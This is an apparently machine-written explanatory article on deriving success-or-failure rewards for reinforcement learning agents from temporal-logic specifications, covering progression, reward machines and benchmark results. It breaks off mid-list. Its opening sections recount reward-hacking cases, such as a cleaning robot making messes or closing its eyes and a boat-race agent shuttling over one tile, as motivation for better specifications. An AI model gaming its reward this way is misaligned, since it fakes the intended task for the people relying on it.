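# Turning structured task specifications into success-or-failure rewards for reinforcement learning agents

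## From an instruction to a verdict to a reward

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error. After each action the agent receives a number, the reward, and training pushes it towards behaviour that collects more reward. Usually a designer writes the rule for calculating the reward by hand for each task. In a line of research that has grown over the past decade, the designer instead writes the task itself as a formula in a logic for statements about time. A program checks the agent's behaviour against the formula, and the result determines the reward.

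### A corridor of five squares

An agent moves along a corridor of five squares in a row: green, plain, start, red and blue. It begins on the start square and can move left or right, but the floor is slippery, so one move in ten fails and leaves the agent where it was. The square the agent stands on is its state, and the two moves are its actions. The states, the actions, and the probability of each next state given the current state and action make up a Markov decision process. The agent does not know these probabilities and has to learn them by moving around. A policy is a rule that gives the action to take in each state, or the probability of taking each action. An episode is one run from the start to some end point, after which the agent returns to the start and tries again.

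Suppose the agent earns a reward of 1 on reaching green, which ends the episode, and 0 for every other step. Training aims at the highest expected discounted return, where the return of an episode is

r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

Here r₀ is the reward for the first action, r₁ for the second, and so on, and γ is the discount factor, a number below 1. With γ = 0.9, two steps left without a slip give a return of 0.9. One slip reduces the return to 0.81, and a four-move detour through red reduces it to 0.729. Discounting makes the agent prefer short routes, which is often desirable, but it can also mean that the policy with the highest return is not the one that best achieves the task.

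### What a hand-made reward mixes together

A one-line reward is enough for reaching a single square, but tasks with several parts are harder. In *Specification-Guided Reinforcement Learning*, Jothimurugan, Bansal and colleagues (2025) give the example of a warehouse robot that has to carry boxes without hitting anything. Its designer must choose when to give a reward, how heavily to penalize a collision relative to the reward for a successful move, and how finely to reward progress along the way. The paper argues that this work mixes two different problems: task specification, which determines what the agent should accomplish, and reward shaping, which determines which intermediate rewards will help it learn. Because a hand-made reward uses the same numbers for both, a reward added as a hint becomes part of the goal.

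The standard illustration is an imaginary office-cleaning robot from *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016). If the robot is rewarded for each mess it cleans up, it may start making messes so that it has more to clean. The reward is a sensible hint, since it gives the robot frequent feedback about a useful skill, but it is wrong as a statement of the task, because people wanted a clean office rather than a large number of cleaned-up messes. *Reinforcement Learning With Temporal Logic Rewards* (Li, Vasile and Belta, 2016) uses the same example to argue for stating robot tasks in logic, though its reward is a graded score, while most of the work described here rewards plain success or failure.

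The robot is fictional, but agents in simple test environments behave similarly. In *Introduction to Reinforcement Learning and Temporal Logic*, Alechina and Logan describe a boat-race environment in which the agent gets 3 points whenever it enters an arrow tile in the direction of the arrow, and a small penalty for going the wrong way. The agent learned to shuttle back and forth over one tile instead of sailing the course. The points were meant to guide it around the track, but the penalty was too small to cancel the points it gained by shuttling.

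The designer of the cleaning robot would write a specification such as "at the end of the shift the office is clean" and attach a single reward to it. The robot then gets no extra reward for making a mess and cleaning it up. If the robot needs hints, the designer can add them separately and check that they don't change the task.

### Propositions and the labelling function

A formula is built from propositions, which are yes-or-no facts about the current moment. The corridor needs three: *red*, *green* and *blue*, each true when the agent stands on a square of that colour. The labelling function takes the current state, and in some versions the chosen action too, and returns the set of propositions that hold. Vaezipoor, Li and colleagues (2021), in *LTL2Action*, liken it to a collection of event detectors that fire when their proposition holds. A walk from the start to red and then back to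 green passes through five squares, and the labelling function turns it into the trace "nothing, red, nothing, nothing, green". The reward depends only on the trace, so different walks with the same trace get the same reward.

The vocabulary can also reintroduce the old problem. In a second version of Amodei and colleagues' example, the robot is rewarded for not seeing any mess, so it closes its eyes. A formula built on the proposition "no mess in view" can be exploited in the same way. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) treats such exploits as an everyday practical matter, and one of its examples is a robot that learns to set off a sensor without completing the task. The logic determines how the basic facts combine, but engineers have to check separately that the detectors register those facts correctly.

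### Five tasks in linear temporal logic

Linear temporal logic (LTL) combines propositions using "and", "or", "not" and a few operators that describe time. "Next φ" holds if φ holds one step later. "φ until ψ" holds if ψ holds now or at some later moment and φ holds at every moment before that. The other two operators are defined using "until". "Eventually φ" is short for "true until φ", and "always φ" is short for "not eventually not φ". Papers often write ◇ or F for "eventually" and □ or G for "always".

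Vaezipoor and colleagues show how far this goes with coloured squares:

- Reach one place: *eventually red*.
- Reach places in order: *eventually (red and eventually green)*.
- Reach either of two places: *(eventually red) or (eventually green)*.
- Reach both, in any order: *(eventually red) and (eventually green)*.
- Avoid a place: *always not blue*.

A formula's meaning can differ slightly from that of the English instruction. An agent that crosses green, goes on to red and then returns to green satisfies the second formula, because the formula allows visits to green before red. A designer who wants to rule this out has to add *(not green) until red*. The *until* operator also handles household instructions, such as the paper's example of opening the living-room window but staying out of the living room until the stove is off.

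Larger tasks are combinations of these. "Go to red, then green, and never touch blue" becomes *eventually (red and eventually green) and always not blue*. This formula is harder to turn into a reward than it looks.

### Three verdicts on an unfinished run

LTL is defined over infinite traces, but an agent only ever produces a finite prefix of one. The problem is to determine what can be concluded from that prefix.

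Software engineers had met this problem before. Runtime verification is the practice of checking a single run of a program against a formal requirement while the program runs. Unlike model checking, which examines every possible run of a known model, it needs no model of the system at all, and that suits a learning agent that does not know its environment's probabilities. Bauer, Leucker and Schallhart, in *Monitoring of real-time properties*, proposed three truth values for the purpose in 2006, and the fuller account by Bauer, Leucker and Schallhart (2007), in *Runtime Verification for LTL and TLTL*, gives the definition. Take a partial trace u and a formula φ. The verdict is

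- **satisfied** if every infinite continuation of u makes φ true,
- **violated** if no infinite continuation of u makes φ true,
- **undecided** if some do and some do not.

The underlying idea comes from *Model Checking of Safety Properties* (Kupferman and Vardi, 2010; first published in 1999). It calls a beginning that already guarantees success a "good prefix" and one that already rules it out a "bad prefix". *A Note on Runtime Verification of Concurrent Systems* (2025) still builds on this definition.

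Bauer and colleagues motivate the third value with a C++ program that must not start any thread before it has finished initialising, a requirement written as *(not spawn) until init*. If a thread starts too early, the monitor should raise an alarm. If initialisation finishes first, the requirement is permanently met. Until either happens, both "yes" and "no" would be wrong.

A verdict of satisfied or violated is final, because whatever holds for all continuations of u also holds for all continuations of any longer sequence that begins with u. An episode can therefore stop once it reaches either verdict. "Every continuation" includes every sequence of propositions that one could write down, even those the environment could never produce, so *eventually green* is still undecided for a robot whose battery has died ten metres short of green.

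Which verdicts a task can earn depends on the form of its formula.

| Task | Formula | Can be confirmed | Can be refuted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reach red | eventually red | yes | no |
| Red, then green | eventually (red and eventually green) | yes | no |
| Red or green | (eventually red) or (eventually green) | yes | no |
| Both, any order | (eventually red) and (eventually green) | yes | no |
| Avoid blue | always not blue | no | yes |
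| Green before any blue | (not blue) until green | yes | yes |
| Green infinitely often | always eventually green | no | no |

*Eventually red* becomes permanently true when the agent steps on red. Until then, no finite trace can refute it, because the agent might still reach red. Formulas like this are co-safe, meaning that every infinite trace that satisfies them does so by some finite point. *Always not blue* is a safety formula, meaning that every infinite trace that violates it does so by some finite point. It becomes permanently false when the agent steps on blue, but no finite trace can prove it, because the agent might still step on blue later. *Always eventually green*, which requires the agent to visit green infinitely often, is neither co-safe nor a safety formula. Any finite trace can continue in a way that keeps visiting green or in a way that never does so again, so the verdict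 stays undecided however long the agent runs. Bauer, Leucker and Schallhart (2008) point out in *The good, the bad, and the ugly* that an ordinary requirement like "every request eventually gets an acknowledgement" has the same problem.

An agent given the combined task, red then green and never blue, might walk to red and then reach green without touching blue. The verdict is still undecided, because the agent could later step on blue. No finite trace can confirm this formula, although a single step on blue refutes it. If the reward is 1 for satisfied, -1 for violated and 0 for undecided, an agent that does the task perfectly gets 0, the same as an agent that never leaves the start square. Vaezipoor and colleagues, who use the formula to illustrate the language, guarantee a non-zero reward only for formulas whose verdict is settled in a finite number of steps, and they name co-safe formulas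 as one such class.

One fix is to specify when the prohibition ends: *(not blue) until (red and ((not blue) until green))*. This version is co-safe. Reaching green after red without touching blue satisfies it, touching blue before then violates it, and nothing the agent does afterwards changes the verdict. For most tasks, this is probably what the person giving the instruction meant.

### When the episode has an end

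The other repair is to declare that the trace stops. *Linear Temporal Logic and Linear Dynamic Logic on Finite Traces*, by De Giacomo and Vardi, studies LTL on finite traces in detail. This logic keeps the same formulas but evaluates them over a trace with a last moment. *Eventually green* is true if green has occurred by then and false otherwise. *Always not blue* is true if the agent has stayed off blue to the end. A "next" at the last moment is false under the usual reading because no moment follows, though some versions add a weak "next" that is true there. Every formula is either true or false, and the combined task with its plain *always not blue* works as intended.

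Bauer and colleagues reject two-valued readings of this kind for monitoring software because the program is still running and the next event may overturn the verdict. That objection is much weaker when the episode really is over, and Alechina and Logan accordingly regard finite paths as the better fit for reinforcement learning with finite episodes. The objection still applies when the episode ends only because of a time limit that the experimenter set for convenience. An agent two steps from green when time runs out is then judged to have violated a task that it was about to complete.

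Fixing the end of the trace produces a verdict, but it also changes the meaning of some formulas. At the last step of a finite trace, *eventually green* can only be true if the agent is on green at that step. So *always eventually green*, which over infinite traces means that the agent must keep returning to green forever, only requires the agent to be on green at the end. An agent could ignore green for the whole episode, step onto it on the final move and receive the full reward.

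### Two ways to pay for a verdict

The simplest reward is binary, with 1 for success and 0 for everything else. Jothimurugan and colleagues show that it exactly matches the specification when the task has a fixed horizon of H steps. The agent receives 1 after step H if the trace satisfies the formula, and 0 otherwise. If a policy succeeds with probability p, its expected reward is p × 1 + (1 − p) × 0 = p, so the policy with the highest expected reward also has the highest satisfaction probability. Discounting doesn't change which policy is best, because the reward always comes at step H and is discounted by the same factor for every policy.

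Vaezipoor and colleagues use the three-valued reward instead. The reward is +1 as soon as the instruction is satisfied, −1 as soon as it is violated, and 0 while the verdict is undecided. The episode ends at the first +1 or −1. The agent therefore receives the outcome at the earliest possible step, and the −1 gives it an explicit reason to stay off blue.

The two maps can rank policies differently. Consider the task *(not blue) until green* without discounting. Policy A reaches green in 60% of episodes and touches blue in the other 40%. Policy B reaches green in 50% of episodes and runs out of time in the rest without touching either. The binary reward averages 0.6 for A and 0.5 for B, so A ranks higher. The three-valued reward averages 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2 for A and 0.5 for B, so B ranks higher. If running out of time counts as a violation, as it does on the finite-trace reading, B drops to 0.5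 − 0.5 = 0 and A ranks higher again. In general, when every episode ends in success or violation, the three-valued reward averages 2p − 1, where p is the probability of success, so it ranks policies the same way as the binary reward. The disagreement comes entirely from episodes that end without a verdict. A designer may well think that touching blue is worse than running out of time, and the −1 builds that opinion into the reward. But the formula was supposed to replace opinions of this sort about how bad one outcome is relative to another.

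Either way the reward is sparse. A warehouse robot on a long route gets no reward until it arrives, and Alechina and Logan warn that an agent rewarded only on completion typically needs a very large number of trials and sometimes never learns the task. They also list a guarantee that the agent's policy conforms to the specification among the advantages of declarative specifications. The reward alone does not provide that guarantee, because it only makes conforming behaviour earn the most reward, and training still has to find that behaviour.

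In the corridor, the agent should move from the start square towards red if it has not yet been there, and towards green if it has. The square looks the same both times, so a policy based only on the current state cannot choose correctly in both cases. Similarly, a reward that depends only on the current state and action is the same for a first visit to green as for one that completes the task. The agent needs a record of what remains to be done, which it can keep by rewriting the formula after every step or by using a small automaton called a reward machine.

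## A robot in two rooms whose doors lock

The formula can serve as the record of what remains to be done. After every step, a program removes the parts the agent has just achieved. This procedure, called progression, comes from Bacchus and Kabanza's work on automated planning in the 1990s. Vaezipoor and colleagues built their learning method, LTL2Action, on progression, and they explain it with a small grid world.

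The grid has two rooms. One holds a blue square and a red square, and the other holds a blue square and a green square. The agent can turn left, turn right or move forward. In the main version of the example, the door locks as soon as the agent enters a room, so the agent can visit only one room. The doors stay open for the first task below, because an agent locked in one room could not reach both red and green.

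### Rewriting a formula step by step

Progression takes a formula and the set of propositions that hold at this moment, and returns the formula that the rest of the trace has to satisfy. There is one rule for each way of building a formula:

- A proposition becomes *true* if it holds now and *false* if it does not.
- "Not φ" becomes "not" in front of the progressed φ.
- "φ and ψ" becomes the progressed φ and the progressed ψ, and "or" works the same way.
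- "Next φ" becomes φ.
- "φ until ψ" becomes "the progressed ψ, or (the progressed φ and φ until ψ)".

The rule for "φ until ψ" is that either ψ starts to come true now, or φ holds now and "φ until ψ" must hold from the next step. The rules for the other two operators follow from it. "Eventually φ" becomes "the progressed φ, or eventually φ", and "always φ" becomes "the progressed φ, and always φ".

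Progressing a formula loses no information about the task. *Teaching Multiple Tasks to an RL Agent using LTL* (Toro Icarte, Klassen and colleagues, 2018) states this guarantee, which goes back to Bacchus and Kabanza. An infinite trace satisfies a formula exactly when the trace without its first moment satisfies the progressed formula.

The co-safe version of "red, then green, no blue on the way" is *(not blue) until (red and ((not blue) until green))*. The table shows one run that succeeds and one that fails after reaching red.

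| Run | Step | Square | What remains | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success | 1 | plain | (not blue) until (red and ((not blue) until green)) | 0 |
| | 2 | red | (not blue) until green | 0 |
| | 3 | plain | (not blue) until green | 0 |
| | 4 | green | true | +1 |
| Violation | 1 | plain | (not blue) until (red and ((not blue) until green)) | 0 |
| | 2 | red | (not blue) until green | 0 |
| | 3 | blue | false | −1 |

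On a plain square, red does not hold yet and "not blue" does, so the whole obligation carries over unchanged. On the blue square, "green" and "not blue" both become *false*. This rules out both ways of satisfying the "until", so the formula becomes *false*.

When the robot steps onto red, the rules applied literally return "*(not blue) until green*, or the original formula", because the "until" rule always keeps the original as an alternative. Any trace that satisfies the original formula also satisfies the shorter one, so the alternative is redundant. Vaezipoor and colleagues remove such redundancy by running Spot, a software library for temporal logic, after every progression. This simplification matters because the reward depends on detecting that a formula has become *true* or *false*. Without it, the formulas can also grow at every step.

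The more natural-looking formula, *eventually (red and eventually green) and always not blue*, becomes *eventually green and always not blue* after the agent reaches red, then *always not blue* after it reaches green. Each further step off blue leaves the formula unchanged and gives a reward of 0. The formula never becomes *true*, so the agent never receives the +1, and training on this reward would teach it only to stay off blue.

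A designer can avoid the problem by checking the formula's syntax. Toro Icarte and colleagues note that a formula is guaranteed to be co-safe if its only temporal operators are "next", "until" and "eventually" and if "not" appears only directly in front of propositions. *(not blue) until green* passes this check, but *always not blue* fails because it uses "always".

### Locked in the wrong room

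Suppose the doors now lock behind the agent. The task is *eventually (blue and eventually green)*, and the agent enters the room with the red square. When it steps on blue, the formula progresses to *eventually green*. The only green square is behind a door that will not open again. Anyone looking at the grid can tell that the agent has failed, but the formula stays at *eventually green* and the reward stays at 0 until the episode times out.

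The agent doesn't get −1, because, as with the robot whose battery died, the verdict depends only on the formula and the trace, and the progression rules contain nothing about doors. The agent has to learn from experience what the doors allow. It sometimes gets +1 after entering the green room but never after entering the red one, so its estimate of future reward for the red room falls to 0.

For this task that is enough, since +1 is more than 0. But the three-valued reward can favour the wrong choice when the right room is risky. Suppose the task is *(not blue) until green*, and the floor of the green room is so slippery that the agent touches blue first in 60% of attempts. Ignoring discounting, entering the green room earns 0.4 − 0.6 = −0.2 on average, while shutting itself in the red room and avoiding the blue square there earns 0. The three-valued reward therefore favours making the task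 impossible, whereas the binary reward would favour trying (0.4 against 0).

### Putting the formula into the state

In the corridor, the agent needed to do different things on the same square depending on whether it had already been to red. Vaezipoor and colleagues solve this by adding the remaining formula to the state, which then records both where the agent is and what it still has to do. The start square with *eventually (red and eventually green)* and the start square with *eventually green* are different states, so a policy can move towards red in the first and green in the second.

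After each action, the environment determines the next square as before, and progression determines the next formula from the propositions that hold. The reward is +1 if the progressed formula is *true*, −1 if it is *false* and 0 otherwise. The next pair and the reward depend only on the current pair and action, so the reward is Markovian again and standard learning algorithms apply. This makes the set of states larger, but the agent has to learn at most two behaviours per square. The formula in the table above can only stay the same or become *(not blue) until green*, *true* or *false*, and the episode ends at the last two. A reward machine keeps the same kind of record, but uses a numbered stage instead of a formula.

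The main theorem of the LTL2Action paper is that this record is all the memory the agent needs. For every starting state and every task in the set, the best policy that uses only the current state and the remaining formula achieves the same expected discounted return as the best policy that can use the entire history of states and actions.

The proof uses the guarantee for progression, under which the two setups give the same reward at every step of every run. For any policy in one setup, a policy in the other can therefore take the same actions and get the same return. In a Markov decision process, some policy that uses only the current state does at least as well as any policy that uses the history. The theorem covers only the best achievable return, so experiments must test whether training finds a policy that achieves it.

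### Why pursuing the next subgoal works half the time

A simpler design gives the agent only the next subgoal. A separate program works out from the formula that blue comes next, and the agent uses its skill of reaching blue. The program then names the next colour. The agent needs just one skill per proposition, however long the task is. Vaezipoor and colleagues call such methods myopic, and they designed the locking doors to show the flaw in them.

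At the start of each episode, the agent receives one of two tasks with equal probability: blue then red, or blue then green. Both rooms contain a blue square, so the agent has to choose a room while its subgoal is still blue. A myopic agent sees only that subgoal, so it has the same input for both tasks and must choose in the same way. If it enters the red room with probability q, it succeeds with probability q on the first task and 1 − q on the second. Its average success rate is q/2 + (1 − q)/2 = 1/2 for any q, so further training cannot improve it. An agent that receives the whole formula has different inputs for the two tasks and can learn to choose the right room each time. In the experiment, the myopic policy succeeded in 50% of tasks, and LTL2Action obtained the maximum reward.

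Where mistakes are reversible, myopia usually slows the agent down instead. Toro Icarte and colleagues use a grid modelled on the game Minecraft, in which building a bridge means collecting wood and iron, in either order, and then using a factory. An agent that learns the shortest route for each subtask and joins the routes takes a longer path than one that plans the whole task.

### One policy for many formulas

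Toro Icarte and colleagues had already used progression to share learning between tasks. The tasks "b, then c" and "d, then c" both progress to *eventually c*, so their algorithm learns three sets of value estimates, one for each task and one for the shared remainder, and updates all three from every step the agent takes. This works for a fixed list of tasks, but a new formula needs new estimates, and the number of remainders grows quickly. A task made of four parallel sequences of five letters each can leave up to 6⁴ = 1,296 different remainders, because the agent can be at any of six stages in each sequence.

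LTL2Action uses a single neural network for all formulas. It represents each formula as a tree, with operators as branching points and propositions as leaves. A graph neural network encodes the tree as one list of numbers by passing information along its links from the leaves upwards. The policy receives this list along with its observation of the world. During training, each episode uses a new random formula.

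The main test environment, LetterWorld, is a 7 × 7 grid in which 12 letters each appear on two squares. The agent can observe the whole grid and has 75 steps. Vaezipoor and colleagues generated two families of tasks:

- **Partially ordered tasks** contain one to four sequences of up to five steps each. The agent has to complete every sequence in its own order but may interleave them. There are more than 5 × 10³⁹ such tasks.
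- **Avoidance tasks** contain one or two sequences of up to three steps, built on the pattern *(not x) until (y and …)*, so the forbidden letter changes as the agent advances. There are more than 970 million.

With so many possible tasks, nearly every test formula is new to the agent. The two most important comparison agents are the recurrent and myopic baselines. The recurrent baseline always receives the original formula instead of a progressed one, so its network has to keep track of what the agent has done. The myopic baseline receives, for each letter, only whether stepping on it now would advance the task, have no effect or make the task fail. The figures below are total rewards on avoidance tasks, averaged over 30 training runs with 100 test episodes each.

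| Agent | Tasks like those in training | Longer sequences (6 steps) | More parallel sequences (3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Graph network with progression | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.57 |
| The same, pretrained on formulas | 0.97 | 0.99 | 0.64 |
| Recurrent network with progression | 0.89 | 0.42 | 0.58 |
| Recurrent network without progression | 0.32 | −0.03 | −0.35 |
| Myopic | 0.88 | 0.71 | 0.58 |

Under the three-valued reward, these averages are the share of successes minus the share of violations, not success rates. A score of 0.98 means the success rate is between 98% and 99%. But a score of 0.32 could mean that the agent succeeded in 32% of episodes and timed out in the rest, or that it succeeded in 66% and broke the rules in 34%. That difference matters a lot for a robot working near something fragile.

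The cleanest comparison in the table is between the two recurrent networks, which score 0.89 with progression and 0.32 without. Keeping the record of the task outside the network evidently helps a great deal. The evidence against myopia is weaker. In LetterWorld, which has no locking doors, the myopic agent scores 0.88, close to the 0.89 of the recurrent network with progression. With three parallel sequences instead of at most two, the myopic agent matches or slightly beats everything except the pretrained network, whose score drops to 0.64. Vaezipoor and colleagues attribute the difficulty to training, which never included more than two parallel sequences.

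Partially ordered tasks cannot be violated, so their total reward is a success rate. The graph network with progression and the myopic agent both reach 1.0, and the recurrent baseline without progression reaches 0.87. The myopic agent is slower, with a discounted return of 0.40 against the graph network's 0.47. At the paper's discount factor of 0.94, that difference is two or three extra steps, similar to the result in Minecraft.

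The pretraining in the second row uses an environment with no spatial layout. The agent names a proposition, which then becomes true, and it learns to bring formulas to *true* in as few moves as possible. This way, it can learn what "until" means before it has to learn how to move around.

In the second environment, ZoneEnv, a simulated robot steers and accelerates on a walled plane with eight coloured circles, two of each colour. It has 1,000 timesteps to finish a task. The avoidance tasks were a single sequence of one or two steps, because longer sequences suffered from sparse rewards. The graph network with progression solved almost all of them, while the myopic agent and the recurrent baseline failed to finish many within the time limit.

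In both environments, the agent received error-free labels. In *Grounding LTL Tasks in Sub-Symbolic RL Environments for Zero-Shot Generalization*, Pannacci, Fanti and colleagues (2026) train the detector and the policy together from images and sparse rewards. They report performance comparable to that with the true labels.

### From formulas to automata

Later work still aims for one policy that handles many formulas, but changes the policy's input. *DeepLTL* (Jackermeier and Abate, 2024) first translates the formula into a Büchi automaton, a finite machine that accepts a trace if reading it takes the machine through certain states infinitely often. A search then lists the routes through the automaton that lead to acceptance. Each route becomes a series of pairs, with each pair giving what to reach next and what to avoid meanwhile. For "blue, then green", the route is "reach blue, then reach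 green". The policy receives the whole series, so it can choose the right room.

DeepLTL trains on random reach-and-avoid sequences rather than formulas, using the same three-valued reward. Given a new formula, it uses its estimates of future reward to pick the most promising route. If a task allows either green or yellow but forbids blue, and blue surrounds the green zone, the agent can head for yellow. The automaton also covers tasks that never end, for which progression never gives a reward of +1.

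Jackermeier and Abate measured success rates on hand-written formulas. On five LetterWorld formulas, DeepLTL scored between 0.97 and 1.00 and LTL2Action between 0.41 and 0.79. On six ZoneEnv formulas, DeepLTL scored between 0.90 and 0.98 and LTL2Action between 0.14 and 0.93. They also ran GCRL-LTL, a method that learns to reach single propositions and chains these skills by searching the automaton. On one LetterWorld task, both GCRL-LTL and DeepLTL succeeded every time, but GCRL-LTL took about 26 steps on average and DeepLTL between 9 and 10.

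Two systems from 2026 address different weaknesses of DeepLTL. DeepLTL lists every combination of propositions that would count as progress, and the lists become long when many propositions can hold at once. StructLTL, introduced by Jackermeier, Giuri and colleagues (2026) in *Zero-Shot Instruction Following in RL via Structured LTL Representations*, replaces the lists with short logical conditions. With four propositions a, b, c and d, the four combinations that contain a but not c become "a and not c". StructLTL's network also uses an attention mechanism to let later subgoals influence how the agent pursues the current one. The paper's motivating example for this mechanism is a room that locks on entry.

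To test this, the same paper changes ZoneEnv so that all green zones disappear when the robot first enters a purple one. On the three tasks that require such foresight, StructLTL succeeded in 92% to 94% of episodes, DeepLTL in 78% to 89%, and GenZ-LTL, a recent method that handles one subgoal at a time, in 49% to 65%.

The other weakness is that the search needs the complete automaton and every accepting route through it before the agent can move. *Semantically Labelled Automata for Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning with LTL Instructions* (Abate, De Giacomo and colleagues, 2026) avoids the search by returning to progression. Its method, SemLTL, labels each automaton state with a formula. For a task that can finish, the label is the progressed formula, and the program builds each state only when the agent reaches it. On a family of LetterWorld tasks whose automata average 1,072 states, DeepLTL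 produced no action in ten minutes. SemLTL built about seven states per task and succeeded in 91% of episodes.

LTL2Action, which tracks the same progressed formula on these tasks, succeeded in 12%. Progression supplies the right information, but the older method's graph network makes poor use of it. SemLTL instead computes fixed features from the formula. One of them, "trueness", is the fraction of true-or-false assignments to the temporal parts that make the whole formula true. *Eventually red and eventually always yellow* has a trueness of 1/4. Once the agent reaches red, *eventually always yellow* remains, with a trueness of 1/2, so reaching red counts as progress. The measure is crude, because *eventually red and always not red* also scores 1/4 even though nothing can satisfy it.

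Using trueness alone also brings back the locked-room problem. Abate and colleagues rebuilt the example with one-way conveyor belts in place of doors. The agent has to fetch a parcel and then either a hammer or a wrench, each in a different room. With features that describe only the immediate effect of each proposition, the agent succeeded half the time, even though the program had the complete formula. With an added feature that records which propositions will matter after the next one, the agent learned the optimal policy.

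### Six methods on the same benchmark

These papers use different tasks, training schedules and measures, so their numbers can't be compared directly. In *JAXOLOTL*, Jackermeier, Cloete and Abate (2026) reimplemented six methods in one code base and trained each ten times per environment. The benchmark includes LetterWorld, ZoneEnv, a simulated robot arm that touches coloured spheres, and a warehouse where a robot carries crates and vases. The table gives average success rates on tasks that can finish.

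| Method | LetterWorld | ZoneEnv | Robot arm | Warehouse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LTL2Action | 0.42 | 0.43 | 0.04 | 0.34 |
| GCRL-LTL | 0.94 | 0.93 | 0.55 | not applicable |
| DeepLTL | 0.87 | 0.92 | 0.51 | 0.80 |
| SemLTL | 0.79 | 0.83 | 0.51 | 0.83 |
| StructLTL | 0.90 | 0.95 | 0.94 | 0.96 |
| GenZ-LTL, simplified observations | 0.99 | 1.00 | 1.00 | not applicable |
| GenZ-LTL, full observations | 0.93 | 0.96 | 0.45 | 0.84 |

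LTL2Action scores 0.42 in LetterWorld, compared with 0.98 in its own paper, and the different measure alone does not seem to explain the gap. A faulty reimplementation is also an unlikely explanation, because the reimplementations came within 1.1 percentage points of the reference success rates on ZoneEnv. The difference in tasks is a more likely one. Vaezipoor and colleagues tested on new formulas from the generator that produced the training formulas, while the benchmark uses ten hand-picked ones. One of these requires eight letters in order, and three contain an *always not* clause, for which progression never gives a reward of +1. The 0.98 shows that the method can handle new formulas of a familiar kind, but not that it can follow any formula.

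GenZ-LTL, a myopic method, has the strongest results in the table. A hand-written program first reduces its observations to "things to reach" and "things to avoid", so the number of colours hardly affects its performance. When the experimenters added more colours to the robot-arm environment, every other method got worse, including GenZ-LTL with full observations. But someone has to write the reduction for each environment, and it doesn't apply in the warehouse.

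An agent can also do well on most of the tasks in the table without looking ahead. Jackermeier and colleagues therefore ran a simplified conveyor test, in which the agent chooses a belt at the first step and only the last subgoal depends on that choice. The success rates of GenZ-LTL and GCRL-LTL fell to 50% as soon as there was more than one subgoal. The methods that receive the full task mostly kept high success rates with up to 32 subgoals. In the ZoneEnv variant with disappearing green zones, StructLTL reached 92.7% and DeepLTL 83.6%, against 70.0% for GenZ-LTL. SemLTL reached only 67.5% although it also receives the full task, so having the full task as input does not guarantee that a policy learns to use it.

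A harder conveyor test supports the same point more strongly. The agent has to find the belts, then explore the room it arrives in, and it receives no reward until it has visited every subgoal in order. As the number of subgoals grew, all the methods that can look ahead performed much worse. Some training runs learned the task perfectly, others settled into always entering the same room, and the rest never learned to collect any reward. Starting with easier tasks did not help, because many runs failed even when the task was to reach a single square.

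## Office errands and the need for memory

A reward machine both tracks an agent's progress and determines its reward. *Using Reward Machines for High-Level Task Specification and Decomposition in Reinforcement Learning* (Toro Icarte, Klassen and colleagues, 2018) introduced the idea with a small office building laid out as a grid. A robot moves one square at a time in the four compass directions. Some squares hold coffee, mail or a fragile decoration that breaks if the robot steps on it, and one square is the office. The basic errand is to fetch coffee and take it to the office without breaking anything.

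### There and back

A simpler errand shows why the robot needs memory. Three squares lie in a row: home, hallway and office. The robot starts at home and has to visit the office and come back. Its last move, from the hallway to home, should earn a reward of 1. A robot that turns back at the hallway makes the same move but should earn 0. A reward that depends only on the current state and action has to be the same in both cases.

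Whatever values the designer chooses for a reward of this kind, some optimal policy fails the errand. There is always an optimal policy that depends only on the current state and takes the same action each time the robot is on a given square. If that action in the hallway is to go home, the robot never reaches the office, and if it is to go to the office, the robot never gets home. At best, the designer can make success and failure tie, which a reward of 0 everywhere also does.

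Krug and Neider (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning with Symbolic Reward Machines*, tested a longer version. Their robot has to visit one inner office, then another, then return to its starting square, for rewards of 1, 2 and 10. Q-learning, a standard algorithm that estimates the future return of each action in each state, did badly when the state was only the robot's position. In a continuous version of the building, a neural network given the last 100 states also did badly. That history should have been long enough to cover the errand, but the network still had to learn which parts of it mattered.

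### The machine for the coffee errand

A reward machine has four parts:

- a finite set of states U, with an initial state u₀;
- a set of terminal states F, at which the episode ends;
- a transition function δᵤ, which takes the current machine state and the set of propositions that hold, and returns the next machine state;
- a reward function δᵣ, which takes the same inputs and returns a number.

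When the robot takes action a in state s and arrives in s′, the labelling function returns the set of true propositions, σ. The robot receives the reward δᵣ(u, σ), and the machine moves from u to δᵤ(u, σ). This is a "simple" reward machine. *Reward Machines* (Toro Icarte, Klassen and colleagues, 2020) gives a tidier version of the general definition, in which each machine state returns a whole reward function over environment states and actions. A designer can then also penalise the robot for the force it uses at every step.

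The coffee errand needs four machine states. Every transition in the table gives a reward of 0 except the one marked.

| Machine state | On a decoration | On coffee | At the office | Elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0: no coffee yet | go to 2 | go to 1 | stay | stay |
| 1: carrying coffee | go to 2 | stay | go to 3, reward 1 | stay |
| 2: decoration broken | end | end | end | end |
| 3: coffee delivered | end | end | end | end |

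Suppose the robot's trace is "office, nothing, coffee, nothing, office". The machine passes through states 0, 0, 1, 1 and 3, and the rewards are 0, 0, 0, 0 and 1. The robot enters the office twice, but only the second visit earns a reward. If the robot steps on a decoration on the way back, the machine goes to state 2 and the episode ends without a reward.

This is the binary reward. Putting −1 on the transitions into state 2 would turn it into the three-valued reward. Alechina and Logan, in *Lecture 2*, suggest a penalty as large as −∞ for a violation. This is an extreme version of the slippery green room problem, because if every route carries some risk to a decoration, a robot that never moves does better than one that attempts the task.

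Adding the machine state to the robot's position makes the reward Markovian again, as adding the remaining formula did. In the there-and-back errand, the robot can now turn one way in the hallway before visiting the office and another way afterward.

A reward machine can branch and loop, so it can reward a robot for every completed round of a patrol. But because its memory is finite, it can check that the robot has delivered three coffees, but not that the number of deliveries equals the number of orders if orders have no upper limit. Alechina and Logan describe two extensions that remove this restriction. Pushdown reward machines add a stack, and counting reward automata add counters. With two counters, an automaton can encode any task that a computer program could check.

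### Compiling a formula into a machine

A designer can write a specification and have software translate it into a reward machine, rather than drawing the machine by hand. *LTL and Beyond*, by Camacho, Toro Icarte and colleagues, proposes reward machines as a common format for translating many specification languages, including LTL on finite traces. The translation goes through a deterministic finite automaton, which has states and transitions like a reward machine but marks some states as accepting instead of giving rewards. The automaton accepts a trace if the trace ends in an accepting state.

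1. A program translates the formula into a nondeterministic automaton, which may have several possible next states for the same input.
2. It makes the automaton deterministic. Each new state stands for a set of old states that the automaton could be in.
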